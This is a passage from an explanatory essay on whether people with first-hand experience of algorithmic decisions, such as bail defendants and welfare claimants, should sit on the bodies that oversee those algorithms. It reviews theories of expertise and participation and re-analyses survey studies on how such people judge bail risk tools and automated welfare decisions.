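# Lived Experience as Expertise in the Oversight of Algorithms

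## What counts as lived-experience expertise, and which bodies oversee algorithms?

Public authorities and companies use algorithms to make decisions about individual people, or to help officials make them. Courts consult them when deciding whether to grant bail, welfare offices use them to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, and social media companies use them to find and remove posts. An oversight body is a board, council, commission or panel that reviews such an algorithm, advises on it or rules on its use. Lawyers, technologists and academics fill most of the places on these bodies, and far fewer go to people who have had a benefit stopped or whose job is deciding which posts break the rules.

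The question is whether people with first-hand experience of decisions made with algorithms should have seats on the bodies that oversee those algorithms and, if so, which experience qualifies, how many seats they should hold and what powers they should have. One reason to include them is that they may know something others don't. A 2022 survey about bail set out to test whether people who have been through a decision judge an algorithm differently from others. If they do, or if they notice faults that others miss, a body without them lacks useful information. Another reason is that people who bear an algorithm's mistakes may deserve a say in its use, even if they know nothing that an expert doesn't. These reasons can call for different members and different powers, and it is easy to argue for a seat on one basis and then design it to suit the other.

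### A bail hearing with a score

In the United States, after police arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. In some courts the judge also receives a score from a risk assessment tool, a formula or program that rates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. One such tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created in 2013 and the initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now helps courts to use. According to APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the tool uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

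Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction for a minor offence and missed a court date eighteen months ago. The algorithm uses nine features, or pieces of information, from the arrest report and his criminal history: his age at arrest, whether the present charge is violent, whether he already had a charge pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony or violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. It returns two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new offence, and a flag for people at elevated risk of violence.

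Each feature is worth points. For the violence flag, a violent charge adds two points, and being 20 or younger on such a charge adds another. A pending charge adds one, an earlier conviction adds one, and earlier violent convictions add at most two. The shoplifter has one point out of a possible seven.

Suppose his scores are 4 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest. The court looks these up in a grid that links scores to conditions of release. Each locality draws up its own grid, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. In one APPR illustration, a person with scores of 1 and 2 goes home on a promise to appear, while a person with scores of 5 and 6 gets pretrial services as well. The judge may depart from the grid. The Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states that the score is only part of the information before the judge, who always makes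 the final decision. But well before the hearing, the designers chose the features and local officials decided what a 4 should lead to.

A score describes a group of people with similar records, so it cannot show whether a particular defendant will be arrested again. APPR gives a success rate of 85% for people who score 2 on the new-arrest scale, which means police arrest roughly 15 in every 100 of them again before trial. A judge's error becomes known when a released defendant disappears, but not when a jailed defendant would have come back, because he never had the chance. The data behind the tool also lack outcomes for people who were jailed. Arnold Ventures collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but, as APPR reports, could analyse only about half of them, because in the others the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete.

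A judge who weighs a score checks one decision, while an oversight body examines whether the court should use the tool at all, and if so, with which features and what grid. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, stresses this difference. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on a person to check an algorithm's output, and concluded from research on such checks that people cannot do them reliably. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. This would shift much of the responsibility for oversight from the judge to whoever reviews the justification.

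### Experience as a kind of expertise

Lived-experience expertise is knowledge of a decision process gained by going through it or working in it, rather than by studying it. Professional expertise comes from training and practice, usually with a certificate, and academic expertise comes from research. The three can overlap. A former prisoner may earn a doctorate in criminology, and a probation officer has both a qualification and years of experience in the job.

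In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) explained when experience amounts to expertise. Earlier research had shown that people without credentials can contribute to technical decisions, but it had not shown where such participation should stop. Collins and Evans called this the Problem of Extension. They rejected the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and wrote of experience-based experts, members of the public with a specialist ability but no degree to certify it. They argued that such people belong to small specialist groups and are not spread through the population.

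Their main case was sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident contaminated their land. The farmers knew the ecology of hill sheep and how rainwater behaved on the fells, and they had farmed for decades near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans credited them with contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to add to the science itself, and thought that in some respects it exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. The scientists needed interactional expertise, which is enough grasp of another group's field to hold a useful conversation with its practitioners. Only one side has to have it, so the farmers did not need to learn radiation science as long as the scientists were willing to learn from them or a go-between could translate.

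Experience alone does not pass the test. Collins and Evans give the example of lying in bed in the morning, which a person may have practiced for years but anyone could master at once. This makes it harder to count the man at the bail hearing as an expert, because a visitor in the public seats could have picked up much of what he saw. The visitor could not have learned why he missed the earlier court date, or what he understood when he agreed to the conditions of release. Someone who has been through the courts many times will know more, including which official assurances to doubt, much as the farmers had learned from long dealings with the Sellafield authorities when to question their statements.

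Collins and Evans were equally strict about credentials, and put scientists who speak outside their own specialism on the same footing as other citizens. A professor of computer science who has never examined a bail tool would have no special standing to judge one. Collins and Evans also separated expertise from the rights of stakeholders, the people with something at risk, who have a political claim to be heard whatever they know. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper from the same research programme, argues against any definition that would let people into the technical part of a decision merely because they invoke expertise.

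Kelley Cotter, who studies how people understand online platforms, defines this expertise more broadly. *Epistemic-Democratic Tension in the Bottom-Up Governance of Algorithms* (Cotter, 2024) holds that everyday people are authorities on what algorithms mean to and for them, even if they lack technical vocabulary. The disagreement is partly about what the expertise is for. The man at the hearing may be unable to judge whether the nine features predict well and still know better than any statistician how a condition of release affected his working week. But if everyone is an expert in this sense, the label does not help anyone choose panel members, which was the worry that led Collins and Evans to restrict it.

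### Four groups at one hearing

The phrase "lived experience" tends to run together four groups of people. At the bail hearing they know quite different things.

The defendant is the decision subject, the person the court is deciding about. He knows the facts behind the tool's inputs. If his record shows a failure to appear, for example, he knows whether he fled, was in hospital or had moved before the letter came. But he cannot see how the tool treats thousands of other defendants, and he may never have seen his own score.

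Relatives are the hard case for a definition of lived-experience expertise, because they go through the effects of a decision without being its subject. If a defendant stays in jail, his mother may know better than he does who collected his daughter from school and what happened to the rent. But she depends largely on his account of what went on in the courtroom or the cell. An oversight body has good reason to count relatives as experts if it wants to understand what detention does to a household, but less reason if it wants to understand the hearing.

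Another group is the people who apply the decision. The officer who prepares the assessment and the judge who reads it see many cases, and can learn which entries in a criminal record are often wrong and when colleagues disregard the score. Caseworkers in welfare offices and content moderators, who decide whether online posts break the rules, have similar roles. These workers usually see little of what happens to a person afterwards. They also have a personal interest in any review of the tool, because it is partly a review of their work. Green places judges alongside police officers, teachers and social workers as "street-level bureaucrats", officials who apply public policy to particular people. But a judge is also a lawyer and fits the usual profile of a board member, unlike a caseworker or a moderator.

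Observers, such as a researcher with the court's data, a reporter or a volunteer in the public seats, watch without being the subject or doing the work. The researcher may be the only one of all these people who can tell whether two groups of defendants with the same score fare differently. However valuable that knowledge is, it comes from study and so falls outside the definition. Belonging to an affected community is not enough to meet the definition either. Someone from the defendant's street who has never been to court is an observer of bail, though they may be a decision subject of the facial recognition cameras in the town centre.

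### The bodies and their members

Some organisations review their own algorithms through internal boards. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023, eight of whom described such a board. Members included privacy officers, clinicians, biostatisticians, managers and, in finance, staff who manage model risk. One government board had representatives of nonprofit organisations, and one health board could call in an expert on health equity. None of the eight descriptions includes a seat for a patient, a customer or any other decision subject. Some of the clinicians presumably work with the tools under review, so in this small sample workers were better represented than the people whom the algorithms assess.

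A public regulator stands outside the organisation and can enforce rules, usually through appointed commissioners and a staff of lawyers and technical specialists. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the British human rights organisation Liberty calls for an independent and properly resourced regulator for police AI. A legislature can set up a task force, typically a temporary group of officials, academics and advocates, or it can investigate for itself. The British House of Commons began its own investigation on 25 November 2026 with the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) into technology in policing. Members of Parliament sit on that committee, and other people can take part only by giving evidence. A platform appeals board, such as Meta's Oversight Board, rules on disputed posts.

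An ordinary resident has a better chance of joining a local ethics panel than any other kind of oversight body. In England, several of these panels advise a police and crime commissioner, the elected official who sets a police force's budget and holds its chief constable to account. The West Midlands committee consists of experts in law, computer science, ethics, social impact and victims' rights, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory* (2024).

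A newer example comes from Cambridgeshire, where in August 2026 the Police and Crime Commissioner invited "professionals" in AI and data science, law and ethics, information security, safeguarding, policing and criminal justice, and "community and public interest perspectives" to join the county's first AI ethics panel. A person whom police had stopped because of a camera's mistake might qualify under the last of these fields, but the notice did not ask for one. That November, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) described the panel's members as independent experts. Yet the same commissioner already relies on residents without credentials to scrutinise officers, through a community panel on which volunteers aged 16 and over review how police deal with the public.

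Neighbouring Bedfordshire went further, at least on paper. The Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Terms of Reference Artificial Intelligence Advisory Ethics Panel* provides for community members alongside the experts, and the draft terms for a subgroup on live facial recognition list "Lived Experience" as a category of member. The draft does not specify what the experience must be of, so a man the cameras misidentified, the victim of a crime they helped solve and a constable who has worked beside the camera van could each claim a place.

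### From consultation to veto

A seat on an oversight body can carry very different amounts of power. People have the least power when the body only consults them, asking for their views and then deciding without them. An adviser helps write the recommendation, but the decision-maker may ignore it. A voting member's choice counts towards the result, though a majority can override it. A member with a veto can stop a proposal alone.

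Ranking participation in this way goes back to Arnstein (1969), whose *Ladder of Citizen Participation* has eight rungs in three bands. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation, in which the powerful aim to "educate" or "cure" the people taking part. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein classed as tokenism because people have a visible place but no influence over the outcome. The top band consists of partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Placation matters most for ethics panels, because on that rung people may advise while others keep the right to decide.

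By that measure, Bedfordshire's panel is no higher than the fifth rung. At a meeting in 2026, a police information security officer asked whether the panel was an authorising body, and staff of the Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner answered that it only makes recommendations. Its members score each system against nine criteria, but staff had told them at an earlier meeting that they could not see some of the documents, partly because the members had not been vetted. The panel can still press the force. One member raised Black residents' concerns about facial recognition and asked whether the police collected performance data by ethnicity. The force had not published detailed figures of this kind, and the panel recommended that it consider a public report on performance and fairness.

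A member's influence can depend more on the body's rules than on the title of the seat. Three of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe had no decision-making power, so a full vote on one of them would only be advisory. Another board approved algorithms only by unanimous vote, which gave every member a veto.

How much power people with lived experience need on an oversight body depends on why they are there. Collins and Evans thought it would have been enough in Cumbria for the scientists to try to learn from the farmers, and on that view consultation can work if the listeners are willing. Arnstein argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. Consultation may satisfy a defendant who wants the court to know why people miss hearings, but one who wants the court to stop counting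 missed hearings against people will need something closer to a share of the power to decide.

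## Do people with first-hand experience judge algorithms differently?

Two research teams found that people with first-hand experience of a decision judge algorithms differently from everyone else, one in a study of a bail tool and the other in a study of automated decisions about welfare benefits. The bail result is fragile. The welfare result is firmer, but the difference it found is small.

### Eight features of a bail tool

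The proposal that oversight bodies seek out lived experience alongside legal and computing skills comes, in this form, from Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*. In December 2021 they surveyed 363 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They excluded those who failed an attention check, skipped the personal questions or gave their politics as "other", which left 329.

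Each respondent imagined reading in a local newspaper that judges in Broward County, Florida, had begun to use a computer program when deciding whom to release on bail. The researchers modelled the scenario on COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that courts use in several parts of the country. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that it was fair to use each of eight features: the number of earlier offences, the description of the current charge, its degree, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race. The researchers did not ask whether the tool was accurate or whether the court should use it.

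The researchers asked the 329 respondents about five kinds of experience: whether they had heard of the scenario before, had worked or trained in law or a related field, had close friends or relatives who had done so, had attended a bail hearing, or had served on a jury. About 48 respondents (14.6%) had attended a bail hearing.

Most respondents thought it fair to use the current charge and the adult record, were less sure about the juvenile record, and objected to age, gender and race. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), a later survey about tools that predict reoffending, found a similar order. In that survey, 91.5% of participants would let such a tool use criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race.

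People who had attended a hearing differed from the rest mainly in their ratings of the juvenile record. They rated juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points less fair than people who had never attended one but were similar in age, politics, education, gender, race and other experience. Averaged over all eight features, their ratings were 0.256 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two juvenile features account for about three quarters of that difference, and the average gap on the other six is 0.09 points.

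### Does the difference survive a closer check?

Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to another. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a test statistic, and by convention a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. The table applies this calculation to the figures published by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if attending a hearing had no connection with the rating. The last two columns give the change in rating for each step toward the conservative end of a five-point political scale, from very liberal to very conservative.

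| Feature | Attended a hearing (standard error) | Test statistic | p-value | One political step to the right (standard error) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offences | −0.317 (0.220) | −1.44 | 0.15 | 0.207 (0.067) | 3.08 |
| Description of charge | 0.028 (0.232) | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.206 (0.071) | 2.90 |
| Degree of charge | −0.110 (0.211) | −0.52 | 0.60 | 0.206 (0.065) | 3.19 |
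| Juvenile felonies | −0.824 (0.259) | −3.18 | 0.0015 | 0.353 (0.079) | 4.45 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | −0.700 (0.271) | −2.58 | 0.0098 | 0.405 (0.083) | 4.88 |
| Age | 0.051 (0.281) | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.216 (0.086) | 2.51 |
| Gender | −0.049 (0.223) | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.104 (0.068) | 1.52 |
| Race | −0.131 (0.194) | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.192 (0.059) | 3.23 |
| All eight together | −0.256 (0.149) | −1.72 | 0.086 | 0.236 (0.046) | 5.19 |

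Both juvenile results are less solid than they look alone, because the researchers compared ten characteristics of the respondents with eight features. Of these 80 comparisons, about four would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance if none of the characteristics mattered. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. Correcting for the eight comparisons that concern bail hearings lowers the cut-off to 0.00625, which the result for juvenile felonies passes but the one for juvenile misdemeanours does not. Correcting for all 80 lowers it to 0.000625, and neither result passes.

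How many comparisons to correct for is debatable. Eight would suit someone who had singled out bail hearings in advance. The researchers had predicted that experience of the decision would matter, but they tested five kinds of experience, which makes 40 comparisons and a cut-off of 0.00125. The result for juvenile felonies just misses that cut-off. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows a small share of the findings to be false, rather than guarding against even one. By that standard, the result for juvenile felonies is significant even among all 80 comparisons, while the result for misdemeanours is significant only among the eight.

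So there is fair evidence of a difference over juvenile felonies and weaker evidence over misdemeanours. The misdemeanours result isn't independent support, because the same 48 people gave both sets of ratings. The size of the felonies gap is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 1.33 points and estimates picked out as the largest of many tend to be too large.

The lack of a difference elsewhere may not mean that experience has no effect. Experience could matter just as much to people's views of race without changing their ratings, because the race rating had hardly any room to fall. The statistical model puts it at 1.08 out of 7 for a baseline respondent, who is very liberal, aged 18 to 24 and has had none of the five experiences. For the same person, it puts juvenile felonies at 4.15 and misdemeanours at 3.39, near the middle of the scale, where people can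 disagree in either direction.

The evidence for a difference by political leaning is much stronger. It passes the eight-comparison cut-off for six of the eight features, and the only two of the 80 results that pass the strictest cut-off both concern politics. But having attended a hearing corresponds to a larger difference than one step along the political scale: 2.3 steps to the left for juvenile felonies, 1.7 for misdemeanours and 1.1 on average. The political difference is easier to detect because every respondent has a place on the scale, whereas only 48 had been to a hearing. The average result for attendance is therefore inconclusive and does not show that experience makes no difference.

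Politics also seems to affect people's judgement differently from attending a hearing. Respondents of every political leaning ranked the features in nearly the same order, from most to least fair, but conservatives gave most of them higher ratings. On a bail panel, a liberal and a conservative might agree that race is the worst feature and the current charge one of the best, but disagree about which of the others are fair enough to use. Having attended a hearing was associated with a lower rating for one part of the record, juvenile misdemeanours. For the baseline respondent, that rating would fall to 2.7, the same as for age. If that pattern is real, people who have attended hearings could alert a panel to a feature that a politically balanced panel of outsiders would have accepted.

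Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that political diversity may be among the most important kinds to consider, at least in the United States, and also call for considerable effort to include people with lived experience. The data support the advice about politics more strongly, although that advice has attracted less notice in debates about who should sit on oversight bodies.

### Who were the 48?

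The survey question was "Have you ever attended a bail hearing?" A defendant would answer yes, and so would his mother, the victim, the arresting officer, a defence lawyer and a reporter. The statistical model adjusts for whether the respondent worked or trained in law or a related field, but it can't distinguish among the others. Some of the 48 may have been observers, who lack lived-experience expertise in the sense used here.

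Grouping together everyone who had attended a hearing could hide a larger difference. If defendants object strongly to the use of juvenile records and victims approve of it, the average will fall in between. Most of the gap could also come from relatives, or from people who went to watch. The researchers had used Prolific's filters to recruit extra people who had been to prison, been victims of crime or served on a jury, but they did not keep this sensitive information or use it in the analysis. Even so, they found only 48 people who had attended a hearing, which is an early sign that such people may be hard to find.

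A survey of this kind also cannot show that the hearing changed anyone's mind, because nobody assigned people at random to attend. Those who end up in bail court may come from neighbourhoods where police arrest many teenagers, and may have disliked the use of juvenile records before they saw a judge. Others may go to watch because they already think bail is unfair. The researchers claim only a correlation when they discuss the study's limits, but their summary says that experience influences people's views.

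The other experiences showed no clear connection with the ratings. This result is more informative for jury service, which 22.5% of respondents had done, than for legal work, because only about 25 respondents had a legal job or education. The researchers calculated that the survey had only a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between that group and other respondents.

The result gives a court setting up a panel a reason to ask people who have been through bail hearings about juvenile records, but it doesn't show that they are right. A former defendant may have seen how a judge treats an offence committed at 15, and may know how little it revealed about the adult defendant, but the survey didn't measure that knowledge. Respondents also took about five minutes to answer, alone and without any evidence about the tool, so the survey can't show whether they or a statistician would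 change their minds after talking to each other.

### When the algorithm decides against you

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the gap could also reflect egocentric bias, the tendency to judge as fair what favours oneself. Someone with a juvenile record, for example, has an obvious reason to want a bail tool to ignore juvenile records. Of the experiences in the survey, attending a hearing was the closest to the decision and arguably the only unpleasant one.

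The survey contains little other sign of this bias. Respondents' own age did not predict how they rated age as a feature, and the same was true of gender and race. White respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies as less fair than respondents of colour did, although young people of colour are more likely to be arrested in the United States. This difference is weak and would not be statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if respondents were judging from self-interest. The researchers suggest that white respondents may have lowered their ratings because they knew about the disparity in arrests.

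Better evidence for egocentric bias comes from an experiment with random assignment. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. After reading how the algorithm worked, each worker submitted an ID and was told that they had passed or failed, a result the researchers had chosen at random. The workers then rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale, and the researchers kept the answers of 579 of them.

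Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair than workers who passed. The researchers also showed some people almost equal error rates for every group and others large disparities, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Seeing the disparities lowered fairness ratings by 0.41 points, so a worker's own result had about two and a half times as large an effect.

A worker who knows their work is good and fails anyway has learned that the algorithm makes mistakes, so a lower rating isn't necessarily selfish. But failing also lowered the ratings given by workers who had expected to fail, and they had less reason to think the algorithm was wrong. Self-interest, or at least disappointment, probably explains some of the effect.

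Women reacted more to failing than men did, and people without a bachelor's degree reacted more than people with a postgraduate education, whose ratings hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that education can help people look beyond their own case. They also advise anyone who uses feedback from users to judge an algorithm's fairness to consider what the algorithm decided about those users.

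An oversight body could apply that advice when it appoints lived-experience members, because it matters whether the tool helped them, harmed them, or both. A defendant who went home after a low score and one who spent three months in jail after a high score both have first-hand experience of the decision. By the same reasoning, a body with no decision subjects isn't neutral. The workers who passed judged a biased algorithm less harshly than those who failed, and many lawyers and academics on oversight boards are like someone who has passed, or who will never have to take the test.

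### What background explains, and what it leaves out

The evidence is mixed on whether an oversight body could get the same range of opinion more easily by choosing members of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, a thesis based on work with the computer scientist James Wright, Albach (2021) analysed answers from 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about algorithms for bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The six cases involved 56 judgements about features in total. Albach tested whether nine demographic characteristics predicted each judgement, and after a Bonferroni correction only 5 of the 504 possible connections were significant.

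Four of the five concerned Black respondents, who were more likely than others to accept the use of the current charge in bail decisions, health history in hospital decisions, and income and employment in loan decisions. But the correction was strict and only 8% of the sample was Black, so Albach could have missed many smaller differences. The thesis shows that the demographic details surveys usually collect explain little of the disagreement, but it did not test political leaning or direct experience of the decisions.

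People's beliefs about whether a feature was relevant or would make the decision more accurate predicted whether they judged it fair. Using these and other beliefs about the features, Albach correctly predicted about 82% of the time whether a respondent would call a feature fair. Much of the apparent disagreement about fairness may therefore be disagreement about facts. For example, two people who argue over the use of juvenile felonies may differ over whether a teenage offence predicts anything about a man of 35, which a statistician could test with the court's data.

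Demographic background matters more when the question is how an algorithm should treat groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, with 1,193 participants in total. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated everyone equally, favoured historically advantaged groups, or favoured groups that had faced discrimination. People of every background liked equal treatment and disliked favouring advantaged groups, but they disagreed about favouring groups that had faced discrimination. In the bail experiment, participants from racial minorities rated that algorithm as highly as the equal one, while white participants rated it as badly as the one that favoured advantaged groups. In the hiring experiment, the disagreement was between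 liberals and conservatives.

That study is the closest follow-up to the bail survey and shares two of its researchers, but it examined identity and politics, not whether people who had been to a bail hearing answered differently. No independent replication of the juvenile-record result seems to have appeared by late 2026. A good one would recruit several hundred people with experience of bail, record each person's role at the hearing, and specify juvenile felonies in advance as the main comparison.

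### Faster benefits or fewer wrongful refusals

The research on welfare has larger samples and a clearer definition of experience. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Nature Communications, 2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in three studies. They asked about a trade-off governments face when they automate benefits. An algorithm can decide a claim sooner than an official, which matters to someone who can't pay the rent, but it may turn down more people who are entitled to the money.

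The first study, in February 2022, surveyed 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were claiming welfare benefits. Participants learned that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim. They then considered 36 versions of an AI program that were one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. For each version, they rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

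People were more willing to let the AI decide when it was faster, and less willing when it made more mistakes. On average, the Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points, and was widest when the AI was only slightly faster and made only slightly more mistakes.

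In September 2022 the researchers repeated the exercise in the United Kingdom with 1,462 people, about half of whom were receiving Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. This time an official would take four weeks, and the AI was up to three weeks faster with up to 20% more wrongful refusals, which gave 20 combinations. The British participants would accept 5 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, about twice as many as the Americans would. Even so, the gap between claimants and non-claimants was almost the same, at 5.7 points. When the AI was as fast and accurate as the official, participants as a whole still leaned slightly towards the official, with an average score of 45.4.

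The gap is probably not an accident, since it appears in two countries with different benefits and different numbers, but it is small. The answers to that last question had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so people within the sample differed from one another far more than the two groups' averages did. If answers to the other questions were about as spread out, a randomly chosen claimant would be less keen on the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. One claimant on a board of ten could easily like the AI program more than the other nine members do. A survey can detect the average view of claimants, but one or two claimants on a board may not share it.

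### Guessing what the other side wants

The researchers also tested whether each group could predict the other's answers. They randomly assigned some participants to answer as if they were in the opposite group, then compared these guesses with that group's actual answers. In the table, a positive error means the guesses overstated how keen the other group was on AI. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

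| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap between the groups | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' error about claimants | +6.4 (4.4 to 8.4) | +4.2 (2.6 to 5.7) |
| Claimants' error about non-claimants | −4.8 (−9.2 to −0.5) | −0.9 (−2.7 to 0.9) |
| Payment for a good guess | None | £0.03 for each answer within 5 points |

Dong and colleagues use the term asymmetric insight for this pattern, in which one group predicts another's views better than the other group predicts theirs. British claimants predicted non-claimants' views very accurately, while non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI.

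People who assumed the other group felt as they did would be wrong by the full gap between the groups, or just under 6 points. British claimants did far better, with guesses that covered about 84% of the distance between their own answers and those of non-claimants. British non-claimants covered about a quarter of the distance in the other direction. In the United States, claimants covered roughly a fifth and non-claimants none, since non-claimants' guesses about claimants were slightly higher than their own group's answers.

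The evidence for an asymmetry comes mostly from the British study. In the American study both groups guessed badly, and the difference between their errors, 1.6 points, could easily be due to chance. The sample had few claimants, so the estimate of their error is imprecise. In the British study the difference is 3.3 points, about 2.7 times its standard error. The researchers had also preregistered their prediction that non-claimants would guess poorly in the British study. They had not done so for the American study, and in an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), they described the American analyses as exploratory. They also concluded in that version that non-claimants had no insight at all into what claimants wanted. In the published paper they write more cautiously that neither group was perfectly accurate.

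British participants who predicted the other group's answers could earn up to £0.60 for good guesses, on top of the £1.60 that everyone received. The non-claimants still erred by 4.2 points, which suggests that they weren't just being careless. The bonus may have helped a little, since the Americans, who had no such bonus, erred by more. But the two studies differed in too many other respects to be sure, and the British study had no group without the bonus for comparison.

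Some non-claimants had claimed other benefits in the past, knew people who were claiming, or expected to claim soon. The researchers found no credible evidence that any of this made their predictions more accurate. This matters for oversight boards, which might well fill a lived-experience seat with such a person, perhaps a former claimant who now works for a charity. Insight may fade once people stop claiming, or experience of one benefit may teach people little about another. But the analysis was exploratory, only about 370 non-claimants made predictions, and fewer had each kind of experience, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. The researchers also did not test former recipients of Universal Credit separately.

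The non-claimants in these studies were ordinary members of the public. Caseworkers, or researchers who interview claimants, might predict claimants' views much better. The studies therefore can't show that the professionals on an existing board would misjudge claimants, but they give a reason to check. A board could do so by asking its members to predict how claimants will answer a short survey, and then running the survey.

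Dong and colleagues warn that well-meaning non-claimants may speak for claimants without realising they have misunderstood them. They recommend involving potential claimants in the design of welfare algorithms or finding technical ways to take their preferences into account. Neither recommendation requires putting claimants on a board. If the only problem were that non-claimants guess claimants' preferences wrongly, a good survey of claimants would solve it for less money and without the risk of appointing someone untypical.

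### A preference the surveys could not explain

The third study is better evidence that claimants should be included in oversight. In December 2024, Dong and colleagues gave 800 Americans, half of them claimants, 30 choices between two AI programs. An official would take 40 working days, and each program was up to 50% faster. Each was also up to 50% more likely to refuse a valid claim, from a baseline of 30%, so a program that was 10% worse would wrongly refuse 33% of valid claims.

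Speed mattered only about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants, even though claimants would be the ones waiting for the money. Accuracy also mattered less to them, but only by about 9%. It should have mattered more if claimants were warier of AI because they would suffer from its mistakes.

The guesses were also less lopsided than in the British study. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' concern for speed by 8.2 percentage points and for accuracy by 4.9. Claimants judged non-claimants' concern for speed fairly well but underestimated their concern for accuracy by 8.0 points. Non-claimants made two errors and claimants made one, but each group's largest error was about the same size, so the results only weakly support the idea of asymmetric insight.

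The researchers suggest that claimants may have other priorities, which non-claimants fail to recognise. They didn't ask what those were, and the study only let people choose between speed and accuracy. The British study gives little support to the idea that claimants want to speak to someone who can correct a mistake, because telling some participants that they could appeal to a human official made no significant difference to how they weighed speed against accuracy. Claimants might instead fear being accused of fraud, which is a real possibility with algorithms such as Amsterdam's Smart Check, which flagged applications for extra scrutiny. Claimants who help design a survey can object if it asks the wrong question, and these results suggest that speed and accuracy may leave out something that matters to them.

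Nobody has yet tested whether that happens on an oversight body. Both teams collected individuals' private answers, and neither compared the decisions of boards with and without lived-experience members. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports that the welfare research is continuing in Denmark, where a collaboration with the national statistics office is to ask vulnerable groups about a wider range of public decisions. That should help show how far claimants' views differ from other people's outside the United States and Britain. To find out whether giving claimants a seat changes a board's work, someone would have to give similar boards the same algorithm to review, put claimants on some of them, and compare what each board noticed and decided.

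## Does having lived through a decision justify a seat?

A survey can show that welfare claimants want something different from an algorithm than other people do, but that alone doesn't justify giving them a seat on a board. Supporters of such seats make four further arguments: that people with first-hand experience know things others miss, that people who bear the consequences deserve a say, that some groups need representatives who share their experience, and that people accept rules more readily when people like them helped to make them. Supporters often combine these arguments, although they can conflict. Cotter, for example, describes an "epistemic-democratic tension" between letting affected people take part and leaving decisions to experts.

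### Knowing what others miss

The argument from knowledge is the most common:

1. People who go through a decision notice facts and harms that others miss.
2. An oversight body judges an algorithm better if it has those facts.
3. Therefore an oversight body should include people who have gone through the decision.

The philosophical case for a seat comes from standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers developed from Marxist ideas in the 1970s and 1980s. Its central claim, Wylie (2003) writes in *Why Standpoint Matters*, is that people at the bottom of a hierarchy may know some things better than the people above them. Wylie adds that all sides in a contentious debate agree that the members of a group do not share a single nature, and that social position does not automatically give anyone more knowledge. As Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade*, some people sincerely believe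 the ideologies that justify their own mistreatment, which would be hard to explain if their position automatically gave them knowledge.

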